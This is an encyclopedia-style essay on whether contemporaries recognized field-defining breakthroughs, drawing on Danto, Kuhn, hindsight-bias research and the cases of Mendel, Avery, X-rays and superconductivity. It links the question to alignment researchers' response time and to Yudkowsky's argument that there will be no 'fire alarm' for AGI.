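# Were field-defining scientific breakthroughs recognized when they happened?

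## What counts as recognizing a breakthrough

A scientific or technical breakthrough is a result that changes what a field can do or what it accepts as true. Examples include the double helix structure of DNA, the transistor, backpropagation (the standard method for training neural networks) and the transformer (the network design behind current language models). Historians, psychologists and philosophers have asked whether and how soon people who live through a breakthrough recognize its importance.

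Accounts of whether a breakthrough was recognized conflict, sometimes about a single event. In one account, a discovery is met with silence, while in another, rivals drop their own projects within weeks. Both can be accurate because they are based on different signs of recognition and different people's reactions. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Predicting history* that significance is relative to observers, who have their own interests and priorities, so the same events can belong to many histories that rank them differently.

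### Grades and groups

Recognition means how contemporaries responded to a result, and it comes in five grades. People have noticed a result when they mention or cite it, whatever they think of it. They have accepted it as true when they reproduce it, or build on it without feeling a need to check it. They judge it important when they rank it above ordinary good work. They judge it decisive when they think that without it the field would have developed in a substantially different direction or taken much longer to reach the same point. They act on it when they change what they are doing, for example by abandoning a project, hiring people, spending money or writing a law.

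The grades of recognition need not come in that order. For example, a firm can buy the rights to a result that its own engineers only half believe, and a critic can say that a finding would be enormously important if true while doubting that it is true.

Five groups can recognize a breakthrough: the discoverers, specialists, the wider field, the press, and officials in governments and funding bodies. The discoverers see the result first but are not always the first to understand it. Specialists are the researchers who were working on the same problem when the result appeared, often in only a handful of laboratories.

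An invented example shows how much groups can differ in when they recognize a breakthrough. In March 1990 two chemists find a coating that triples the life of a battery, and one of them writes in a notebook that the petrol car is finished. Three rival laboratories reproduce the result by June, and two of them give up their own coatings. The rest of electrochemistry cites the paper nine times in five years, and a local newspaper gives it one paragraph. In 2001 an energy ministry concludes that the country's transport industry depends on the coating, and pays for a factory. Someone who counted citations or searched newspapers would probably conclude that contemporaries ignored the result, but someone who read the rivals' laboratory records would not. The recognition lag, meaning the time from a result to a stated group's judging it decisive, is a matter of days for one chemist and eleven years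 for the ministry. A claim that "nobody noticed" or "everybody knew" is therefore not very informative without a group, a grade and a date.

### Why "decisive" waits on later events

Whether a result was decisive depends on what came afterwards, so nobody can establish it on the day. The American philosopher Arthur Danto made the general point in the 1960s with his idea of a narrative sentence, which refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier. His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", which describes the war's start but also refers to its end in 1648. Nobody could have said it truthfully in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last.

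More information would not have helped people at the time recognize a breakthrough. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who writes down everything as it happens, including what people are thinking. The chronicler's entry for 1618 would include every detail of the defenestration of Prague, when Protestant nobles threw the emperor's officials out of a window, but not the fact that the Thirty Years' War had begun. Chiel van den Akker (2025), in *Knowledge and Narrative*, cites the philosopher Louis Mink for the same point about ideas, that only in stories told afterwards are "battles decisive, and ideas seminal".

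Danto's argument shows that contemporaries could not have known a result was a breakthrough, but they could still have predicted it. Van den Akker illustrates the difference with Danto's own 1965 book. A reader that year might have called it an instant classic, with good reason, and been right, but no reader yet had the evidence that it is one, such as the new edition of 1985. A contemporary who judges a result decisive is likewise making a forecast. Risi and colleagues treat the word "historic" the same way, as a prediction about how future historians will rate an event. People who have to act can seldom wait for anything better than a forecast. Forecasts can be careful or careless, and how good contemporaries' forecasts were is a question for evidence.

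Robert Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, accepts the argument about 1618 but doubts that it matters much in practice. He gives two reasons why understanding comes late: sometimes the future is still open, as it was in Prague, and sometimes observers can already see everything relevant but lack the concept for it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining the rocks of Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales, and noticed none of the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Astronomers photographed black holes before anyone understood what the images showed. No inquiry in 1618 could have revealed how long the war would last, but Northcott points out that new concepts usually come from inquiry. Harder thinking may therefore shorten the delay in recognizing a breakthrough when observers lack a concept, but not when the future is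 still open.

### When the clock starts

Measuring how long a breakthrough took to be recognized requires dates for both the breakthrough and its recognition. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that the most interesting discoveries have no exact date. He reasoned that discovering a new kind of thing means recognizing both that something is there and what it is, which takes time.

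Oxygen is Kuhn's main case. The English clergyman and chemist Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning bodies gave off. That same year the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier described the gas as air itself, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, though he still believed it contained "caloric", a supposed matter of heat that remained part of science until the 1860s. Kuhn concludes that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774, that somebody had by 1777 or shortly after, and that any more exact date is arbitrary.

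The discovery of X-rays took less time. The German physicist Wilhelm Roentgen noticed a screen glowing when it should have been dark, and then hardly left the laboratory for seven weeks. Kuhn places the discovery somewhere between November 8 and December 28, 1895. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow without recognizing its significance.

An uncertainty of three years in the starting date hardly affects the claim that a field took thirty years to catch on, but it invalidates the claim that specialists saw the point within months. Kuhn's cases also show that discoverers don't always recognize their own discoveries, since Priestley never accepted that oxygen was a separate substance. Recognition can divide a profession too. Lord Kelvin, among the most eminent physicists alive, at first called X-rays an elaborate hoax, while colleagues who could not doubt the evidence were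 plainly staggered by it.

### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Most accounts of how people received a breakthrough come from writers who already know it was one. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975, reprinted 2003) describes three experiments in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in students in Israel.

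In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group learned nothing about how the event ended. Four other groups read the same passage with one more sentence, which named one of four possible outcomes as the true one; for three of the four groups that sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, in the light of the passage. For the Gurkha war, one set of students gave these average answers:

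| Outcome | Probability from students told no outcome | Probability from students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events. In every one, students rated an outcome as more likely when it had been reported to them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Their belief about the outcome also affected how they weighed the evidence. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

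In the other two experiments, Fischhoff told new students an outcome. He asked one group to answer as if they did not know it, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. He asked the other group to guess, as historians must, how people who did not know the outcome had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. Telling students to set the outcome aside barely reduced its effect on their answers.

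Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found an effect that was real under some conditions but small overall, with a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failures. The bias probably nudges judgments more often than it reverses them. Even a small shift matters when the dispute is whether contemporaries thought a result important or decisive, because it can change the answer from one to the other.

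People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had students estimate the probability of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Later, they asked the students without warning to recall their estimates. For events that students believed had happened, 67% of them generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had when asked after two weeks, and 84% did when asked after three to six months. The difference between those two figures just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bias was much weaker for events that students thought had not happened. Memoirs about breakthroughs may be prone to the stronger bias, because they describe events that did happen and are written decades later.

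Hindsight can make a breakthrough's early reception seem better or worse than it was. Participants who recall having seen it coming may be remembering a confidence they gained only later. Complaints of neglect may come from judging colleagues by what became obvious only after the outcome was known, which can make a respectful reception look like a failure to see the work's importance.

Documents from the time are therefore better evidence than memoirs. A letter, a laboratory notebook, a referee's report, a newspaper story or a budget shows what somebody thought before the outcome was known. An interview or an anniversary speech is evidence of what somebody later remembered, and should be labeled that way. In their 1939 report on the splitting of uranium, for example, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann wrote that their chemistry pointed to barium, but that as nuclear chemists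 they could not yet make a leap that would "contradict all previous experience of nuclear physics". That hesitation would probably be missing from a recollection written after the atomic bomb.

Dated documents can also mislead, because someone chooses them afterwards. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Anyone who searches the archives for a letter predicting the importance of a famous result will probably find one. To judge how much that letter shows, one also has to look for results that contemporaries praised just as highly but that came to little.

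### Why alignment researchers ask

AI capabilities are the tasks AI systems can perform. Alignment is the work of making those systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A capability-defining insight is a new idea that lets AI systems do far more than before, either immediately or after developers scale it up with more data and computing power.

Alignment researchers mostly develop and test their methods on existing systems. A new idea could produce systems on which those methods fail, and the response time is how long it takes to find and fix the failures. Whether researchers can do this before the new systems are widely used depends on how soon they recognize the idea, and past breakthroughs are among the few sources of evidence on that. Alignment researchers may include neither the idea's discoverers nor specialists in its field, and they may learn of it late if the company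 that found it keeps it private. Recognition ultimately counts only if they act on it, because reading, believing and admiring a paper without changing their plans does not prepare them for the new systems.

There are three competing views of what the historical record implies. The first is that a breakthrough's importance is clear only in hindsight, because it depends on later events that contemporaries can't foresee. The second is that specialists recognize its importance at once, and that accounts of neglect come from asking non-specialists. The third is that no single insight is decisive, because other researchers are usually close to the same result and progress comes from many contributions together.

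## The view that importance shows only in hindsight

A breakthrough can go unrecognized without anyone being careless or hostile. A result becomes important through what later researchers do with it, and they often need something else to exist first, such as a theory, an instrument or a manufacturing method. Until then, a decisive result can look like a curiosity, and a specialist who sets it aside is making a sensible choice. The main support for this view comes from two cases in genetics. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists built a science on them only after 1900. Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published evidence in 1944 that genes consist of DNA, but most geneticists accepted this only after 1952.

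### Resistance and prematurity

The American sociologist Bernard Barber looked for the causes of such delays in scientists themselves. In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), he noted that scholars had paid far more attention to religious and ideological opposition. He thought scientists' own resistance had ordinary causes. They hold theories that a new result contradicts, and they have fixed ideas about method, such as a distrust of mathematics in biology. They also discount work by people of low standing or from outside their specialty. Mendel, an obscure monk who sent botanists a paper that relied on ratios, faced several of these obstacles at once. Barber's account explains why delays are common, but it doesn't show that they are unavoidable, since a better-connected Mendel might have been taken more seriously.

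In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent gave a reason why even fair-minded colleagues might fail to recognize a discovery. He called a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications by simple logical steps to canonical knowledge, meaning what the field generally accepts. He wanted to avoid a tautology, since "ahead of its time" explains nothing if it means only that a discovery had no impact at the time. One can check for logical links when a result appears, before anyone knows what impact it will have.

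Stent applied the test to a current claim. In the early 1960s, experimental psychologists had begun to report that they could transfer a memory by training an animal and injecting an extract of its tissue into an untrained one. The finding would have been enormously important if true, but few neurophysiologists bothered to check it. Stent thought this was because no reasonable chain of inference connected what they knew about the brain to the idea that memories are stored in nucleic acid or protein.

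Between 1914 and 1916, the chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, with strong experimental support. Leading authorities thought it ridiculous because it conflicted with the electrical forces that physicists had just discovered in matter. Quantum theory made his results conceivable in the 1930s, but chemists rediscovered his theory only in the 1950s. Polanyi nevertheless defended the people who had rejected it, arguing that science needs a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted picture.

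That presumption delayed acceptance of a good theory by decades, but it also spared neurophysiologists from pursuing experiments that Stent described as difficult to repeat. Prematurity therefore does not show that a claim will prove important, since false claims are often premature too. Stent's criterion also gives no reason to expect delayed recognition of breakthroughs that simple steps connect to accepted knowledge.

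### Mendel's peas

From 1856 to 1863 Mendel crossed varieties of pea at an abbey in Brno. The hybrids resembled one parent, but the other parent's trait came back in about a quarter of the next generation. He explained the proportions by supposing that each parent contributes distinct elements, which separate again when the hybrid forms its pollen and egg cells. He lectured twice on the work in 1865, published it in the local society's proceedings and sent copies to botanists across Europe. Vyskot and Siroky (2022) report in *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel’s birth* that Brno's newspapers praised the lectures but that contemporaries mostly ignored the discovery.

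Stent thought Mendel's work fitted his criterion for a premature discovery. In the 1860s nobody could connect discrete units of heredity to anything in anatomy or physiology, and biologists did not reason statistically. By 1900 microscopists had watched chromosomes divide, and biologists commonly used statistics.

Mendel saw the difficulty himself. In an 1867 letter, reproduced in the biographical article *Johann Gregor Mendel*, he called his results "not easily compatible with our contemporary scientific knowledge". He said that his lectures had met "divided opinion" and that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to repeat the experiments. The letter is better evidence than any later complaint of neglect because he wrote it before his work became famous.

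More people read Mendel's paper before 1900 than is often claimed. *The Reification of Mendel* (Brannigan, 1979) lists the citations from that period. Hermann Hoffmann summarized the paper in an 1869 book on species and varieties, and W. O. Focke cited it fifteen times in an 1881 book on plant hybrids. Other authors copied Focke's reference into the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a guide to botanical literature. Hoffmann and Focke found nothing remarkable in the paper. They took Mendel to have confirmed that hybrids tend to revert to the parental forms, which earlier plant breeders had already reported. I. Schmalhausen, a student in St. Petersburg, appears to have understood both the separation of the elements and the ratios, but he read Mendel only after finishing his own research and discussed the paper in the appendix to his 1874 thesis.

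Mendel's most eminent reader was the Munich botanist Carl von Nägeli, who corresponded with him for years. Nägeli saw that the paper concerned inheritance but did not believe its central idea. *How Mendel’s Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* quotes notes in which he reasoned that a plant descended from a hybrid must keep some of the other parent's element in its body, so the forms Mendel thought stable would sooner or later vary again. In the grades of recognition, Nägeli noticed the result but did not accept it as true.

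Brannigan goes further and denies that there was a revolutionary discovery to miss in 1866. He reads Mendel's paper as ordinary work in a tradition of research on whether crossing could produce new species. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak all announced similar results. Correns received de Vries's article on April 21 and had his own ready by the next evening. By naming the finding after Mendel, he settled a quarrel over priority that he would otherwise have lost to de Vries. The English biologist William Bateson then used Mendel's work to support his side in a dispute over whether evolution proceeds by jumps. De Vries thought Mendel was being overrated and refused to sign a petition for a memorial to him. Müller-Wille (2018) recounts in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* that the statistician R. A. Fisher had made a point similar to Brannigan's in 1936.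 Fisher thought that each generation had found in the paper only what it expected to find.

Brannigan's reply shows that people read and cited Mendel, but the delay in recognizing his work was no shorter. Mendel's paper remains the best-known candidate for a sleeping beauty, a paper that researchers cite little for years and then heavily. If Brannigan is right that it became revolutionary because biologists' questions had changed, its importance depended on later events, as the hindsight view holds. Nägeli's notes are some evidence against Brannigan's view, since they show that one contemporary understood a claim about heredity and rejected it.

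### Avery and the transforming substance

In 1928 the English pathologist Fred Griffith injected mice with live, harmless pneumococci, the bacteria that cause pneumonia, along with heat-killed bacteria of a virulent type. The mice died, and he recovered live virulent bacteria from them. Something in the dead bacteria had permanently transformed the live ones. Avery's group at the Rockefeller Institute in New York spent years purifying that substance, and in 1944 they identified it as DNA. Bearn (1985) reports in *Avery, MacLeod, and McCarty* that only enzymes that also broke down DNA destroyed the substance's activity, and that it still worked at a dilution of one part in 600 million.

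Their paper stopped short of calling the substance a gene. But the Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet, who visited Avery a month after the group submitted the paper, wrote to his wife in December 1943 that Avery had achieved "nothing less than the isolation of a pure gene".

H. V. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, examined the response in publications of the time rather than in memoirs. Geneticists would have had trouble finding the paper. It appeared in a medical journal, of which British libraries held 36 copies, at least 20 of them in medical or veterinary collections. The title contained few if any words that a geneticist would have looked for, and McCarty's own summary for *Biological Abstracts* left out the genetics. News spread by word of mouth anyway, but Wyatt found that most geneticists made little of it in print:

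| Occasion or publication | Treatment of Avery's work |
|---|---|
| Hermann Muller's lecture "The Gene", Royal Society, 1945 | About 3% of the lecture on nucleic acid; left open whether DNA or an attached protein was responsible |
| Cold Spring Harbor symposium on heredity in microorganisms, 1946 | One of 27 papers came from Avery's group; several other speakers referred to the work |
| Cold Spring Harbor symposium on nucleic acids, 1947 | None of the three authors attended; the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called the experiments "epochal" |
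| Srb and Owen's genetics textbook, 1952 | Less than a page on the experiments, and no mention of Avery |
| *Advances in Genetics*, an annual founded in 1947 | No reference until 1955 |

Wyatt concluded that by 1952 only a few influential people had accepted that DNA might carry genetic information. Stent found much the same in the proceedings of a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics. Only one of its twenty essayists gave Avery more than a passing mention, and that essayist doubted that the active substance was pure DNA. Stent blamed the tetranucleotide hypothesis, the belief that DNA repeats the same four units in the same order. If so, DNA would be as monotonous as starch and could hardly specify thousands of different genes. By 1950 Chargaff had removed this obstacle by showing that the proportions of the units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase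 reported that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of its DNA enters the cell and most of its protein stays outside. Stent remembered the effect of their report as immediate and dramatic, although the historian Robert Olby has argued that even the double helix drew little attention when it was published the following year.

Two scientists who had worked through those years objected to Wyatt's account. In *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (1972), Joshua Lederberg called Avery's name a "household word" among geneticists, too familiar to need a citation. He relied partly on memory but also cited dated evidence. He had included the 1944 paper in a 1951 collection of readings for graduate students. The geneticist Sewall Wright had also written in a 1945 review that the results suggested the "chemical isolation and transfer of a gene", a phrase Wyatt left out when quoting him. In *Avery in Retrospect*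 (1972), N. W. Pirie recalled that scientific communication did not properly resume after the war until 1947, and judged that biologists absorbed the result about as quickly as anyone could have expected.

Citation counts support Lederberg and Pirie's view that people knew of the work. Stegenga (2011), in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, reports more than 300 citations of Avery's paper between 1945 and 1954. The historian Ute Deichmann took such figures to show immediate appreciation. Stegenga disagrees, because most of the references were vague about what the transforming substance was and many early ones came from Avery's own associates. Leading textbooks still described genes as proteins, or as compounds of protein and nucleic acid, into the late 1950s and early 1960s.

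Bearn found evidence that weakens Stent's explanation. Avery's colleague Alfred Mirsky insisted that traces of protein might be causing the transformation. Muller agreed with Mirsky, and for that reason concluded that the substance was genetic. He pictured bits of chromosome, protein included, floating free and lodging in the recipient bacteria. Geneticists could therefore connect transformation to what they already believed, as long as they doubted that the substance was DNA. The tetranucleotide hypothesis explains why they doubted Avery's chemistry, but not why so few pursued what Muller took to be a gene in a test tube. Wyatt suggests that few did because the evidence concerned one trait in one bacterium, and because classical geneticists could not use transformation in their own experiments.

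Hershey and Chase's experiment, which did persuade geneticists, rested on weaker evidence than Avery's. About a fifth of the viral protein stayed with the infected cells, yet, as Wyatt noticed, nobody raised the charge of contamination that had been made against Avery. The National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery* also rates Avery's work as the more careful of the two. Accepted knowledge had changed between 1944 and 1952, largely thanks to Chargaff. He had switched his laboratory to nucleic acids right after reading Avery's paper, so one specialist's quick recognition helped produce the knowledge that others had lacked. The case supports the hindsight view for geneticists as a group, who took about eight years to recognize the importance of Avery's result, but not for every individual.

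### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky was similarly pessimistic about whether people would recognize a future breakthrough, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2017 essay, he argued that no event would ever make AGI's approach obvious to everyone, disagreeing with people who held that work on alignment could wait until AGI was visibly close.

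Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted. Each student looked to the others for a cue and saw people trying to look calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for going.

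The essay gives several reasons why AGI will have no such alarm. Big developments often seem decades away even to the people about to produce them. Their timing depends on what the best-informed researchers know, so everyone else's sense of the difficulty is a poor guide. Researchers judge difficulty by what is hard with today's tools, although better tools keep making hard things easy. They seldom have a worked-out model to support their confidence. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

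Impressive achievements do not settle whether AGI is near, because each one can show instead that the task was easier than people had thought. Yudkowsky argued that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned more about chess than about general intelligence. He expected every future sign of AGI to be just as open to argument until AGI was running.

He also cited a survey of machine learning researchers as evidence of poor forecasting. Researchers asked when machines would be able to do every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while those asked about every occupation gave the same chance only after 121 years. The survey's design may explain part of that gap, because the researchers who gave the later date had first answered questions about particular occupations. Even so, the inconsistency shows that such forecasts are unreliable.

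### What the Wright and Fermi stories show

Yudkowsky's historical evidence is mainly two anecdotes. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one.

Both anecdotes rest on later memories. Wilbur told the fifty-year version in a speech in France in 1908. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* repeats it, but *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, gives the figure as a thousand years. That figure goes back to Orville's recollection in a biography published in 1943. We can safely conclude only that Wilbur was despondent after the disappointing glider trials of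 1901, since the versions agree on that. People usually remember having more foresight than they had, so a memory of having been wrong deserves some trust.

The Fermi story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recorded it about two decades later. By his account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky's wording makes Fermi sound surer than he was, since a ten percent chance is not an impossibility. Fermi also gave his estimate before anyone had measured whether uranium released enough neutrons, and he was soon working on that measurement himself. Yudkowsky also says that in 1940 Fermi still thought nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits he has lost the source, so the claim should not be used as evidence.

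Even if both stories are accurate, they concern prediction rather than recognition, because there was no airplane to recognize in 1901 and no chain reaction in early 1939. The Wrights flew on December 17, 1903, and the same day they telegraphed "success" to their father and asked him to inform the press. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* also cites a *New York Times* article that put flight one million to ten million years away. That was another poor forecast, published about ten weeks before the Wrights flew.

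Outsiders did fail to recognize the Wright brothers' airplane at first. Yudkowsky notes that some eminent people still called flight impossible four years after the brothers first flew. *Scientific American* doubted their reports in 1906, and most doubters gave in only when Wilbur flew in public in France in 1908. But the brothers did not fly between late 1905 and the spring of 1908, partly to protect their design while they looked for buyers. The doubters were mostly judging rumors of a machine they had not seen, so their doubt is weak evidence of how specialists judge a result they can examine.

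The forecasts may have been reasonable. Suppose a breakthrough has a one-in-fifty chance of arriving in any given year, whatever happened in the years before. The expected wait is then fifty years, and it stays fifty years until the breakthrough happens. The chance of success within two years is only about 4% (1 − 0.98²), but it can happen, so "fifty years" can be a sound estimate two years before the event, though it gives no warning. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. He chose his examples because success followed quickly, so they are not evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

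MIRI's newer statements still make the forecasting argument but no longer use the fire alarm analogy. MIRI expects the date of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to stay unclear until it is imminent or already exists, so it urges policymakers to act before they know how much time is left. The book's supplement makes the same point with the example of Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

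MIRI also reports Yudkowsky's guess that superintelligence requires zero to two more innovations as important as the transformer. This supports a narrower version of the hindsight view, in which researchers might see at once that a new idea matters but not know whether it is the last one needed. The same uncertainty applies to the complements a breakthrough needs, because nobody can count the missing ones in advance.

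Yudkowsky's point about people waiting for one another holds up better than his historical claims. It would apply even if every specialist recognized the breakthrough, because people can judge a result important and still not act on it. The students in the smoke experiment could all see the smoke. But they were strangers with a few minutes to decide, while researchers can compare notes, publish their worries or sign a joint statement. People also obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and a research community could likewise agree in advance on which result would trigger which response. Yudkowsky doubted that people would agree on such a sign and expected any two proposals to differ completely.

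Predicting imminent AGI has become more respectable since 2017. MIRI points out that heads of leading AI companies now do so publicly, and that even Yann LeCun, a skeptic who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Yudkowsky had said such a change might happen, but predicted that people would still disagree about whether it was time to act.

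## The view that specialists see it at once

On this second view, specialists may fail to predict a breakthrough, but they usually know within weeks that someone has solved their problem. They know which approaches have failed and what a solution would have to do. Many have the equipment to repeat the work, and they fall behind if they ignore a rival's success. If so, stories of neglect come mostly from looking at newspapers, textbooks or neighboring fields. Even Avery's case partly supports this view, since Burnet and Chargaff quickly saw the importance of his work.

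Mendel's case is harder to explain this way. Nägeli had studied hybrids himself and still disbelieved Mendel. One could reply that nobody else in 1866 was working on Mendel's question, so there were no specialists to convince, but that reply becomes circular if "specialist" ends up meaning anyone who saw the point. The view is defensible only as a claim about what usually happens, and testing that claim requires counting cases.

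### How common delay is

Barber based his account of resistance on cases of resistance, so it cannot show how often resistance occurs. In *Professional Standing and the Reception of Scientific Discoveries* (1970), the American sociologist Stephen Cole used citation counts to study whether an author's rank affected how quickly other scientists took up a paper. He found that good papers were likely to be recognized early whoever wrote them. Rank mattered more for lesser papers, which spread faster when their authors were eminent. Little-known scientists also drew more attention if they had an eminent co-author.

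However, Cole's method could not detect very long delays, because he judged a paper's quality by the citations it received a few years after publication. A paper ignored for three decades would have counted as weak in his data, so his findings are much better evidence against delays of a year or two than against delays like Mendel's.

The citation researchers Glänzel and Garfield also concluded in 2004 that delayed recognition is the exception, writing that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. That is fast compared with Mendel's case but much slower than "within weeks", and a citation shows only that somebody noticed the paper. The historian Yves Gingras has used the same kind of evidence to dispute the double helix's supposedly quiet reception. Seeing what specialists did in the first weeks requires looking at individual cases.

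### X-rays

On December 22, 1895, six weeks after he first saw his screen glow, Roentgen photographed the bones in his wife's hand. He presented his report to the Physical-Medical Society of Würzburg on December 28, and the society printed it almost immediately, according to Linda Hall Library. The journal was obscure, but according to History of Information's *Rontgen Discovers X-Rays*, its publishers also sold the paper separately and had to reprint it several times.

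Newspapers reported Roentgen's discovery within about a week. A Vienna newspaper ran the story on January 5, 1896, and foreign correspondents cabled it home. *Perspectives*, an article on the Nobel Prize website, quotes London's *Daily Chronicle* of January 6 on "a sensational discovery" that scientific circles were discussing. The next day the *Standard* told readers there was "no joke or humbug in this matter". *Nature* published an English translation of Roentgen's paper on January 23, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *The new light*. Researchers produced roughly 1,000 publications on the rays within a year, and Roentgen received the first Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901.

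Doctors acted almost as quickly as the newspapers. The American Physical Society reports that Emil Grubbe, a Chicago electrotherapist, irradiated a woman with breast cancer within days of the announcement. Grubbe himself made that claim decades later, so it should be treated with caution. The papers that reported relief of cancers by the end of 1896 are more reliable evidence.

Some physicists doubted the news at first. Besides Kelvin, Siemens Healthineers' *Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen* names Otto Lummer, a Berlin professor and good friend of Roentgen's. These doubts could not last long, because many physics laboratories already had the necessary vacuum tubes and could try the experiment themselves.

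They had owned those tubes for years without discovering X-rays. In February 1890 the physicist Arthur Goodspeed, at the University of Pennsylvania, accidentally made an X-ray image of some coins. World History Encyclopedia recounts that he complained to the supplier of his photographic plates about the shadowy shape, then filed the picture away. He understood it only when Roentgen's paper came out almost six years later. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) calls discoveries that look overdue in retrospect "postmature", and X-rays probably qualify. Specialists quickly recognized the discovery once Roentgen had described it, but at least one of them had earlier mistaken the evidence for a faulty plate.

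### High-temperature superconductivity

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a critical temperature. By the mid-1980s the highest known critical temperature had been about 23 kelvin (−250°C) for more than a decade, and some laboratories had given up looking for a higher one. In January 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, saw signs of superconductivity at up to 35 kelvin in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. They cautiously put the word "possible" in their paper's title.

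Garisto (2023) reports that the paper received no citations for the rest of 1986 and more than 1,000 in 1987. Citations lagged behind physicists' interest. In autumn 1986, a group at the University of Tokyo repeated the experiment and showed that the material expels magnetic fields, as a true superconductor must. After physicists heard this at a meeting in Boston in early December, laboratories in several countries started work on copper oxides. Their papers, which cited the original, came out in 1987.

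The lag between the paper and that rush depends on the paper's publication date, which is disputed. Garisto gives June 1986, while Pendlebury, in *On the crest of a superconductivity tsunami*, gives September. Specialists therefore took three to six months after publication to judge the result important, but only days or weeks after Tokyo confirmed it, so most seem to have waited for someone else to check it.

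Early in 1987 several groups reported related oxides that were superconducting above 90 kelvin. This mattered in practice because they could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin. AIP's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, a news report from that year, describes more than a thousand physicists crowding the lobbies of the New York Hilton on March 18. They waited over an hour for the doors to open on an evening session with 51 speakers that ran into the next morning.

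Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October, nineteen months after submitting their paper. Europhysics News (1988) commented in January that few would doubt the wisdom of making the award so soon. Physicists were right about the physics, but those who also expected lossless power grids and levitating trains within a few years were wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where a function now called the zeta function equals zero. The conjecture governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and became the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

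Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters on Metaculus were still predicting 2035 just before the announcement. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated about 2050. Yudkowsky complained about forecasts like these, but they did not slow recognition of the proof.

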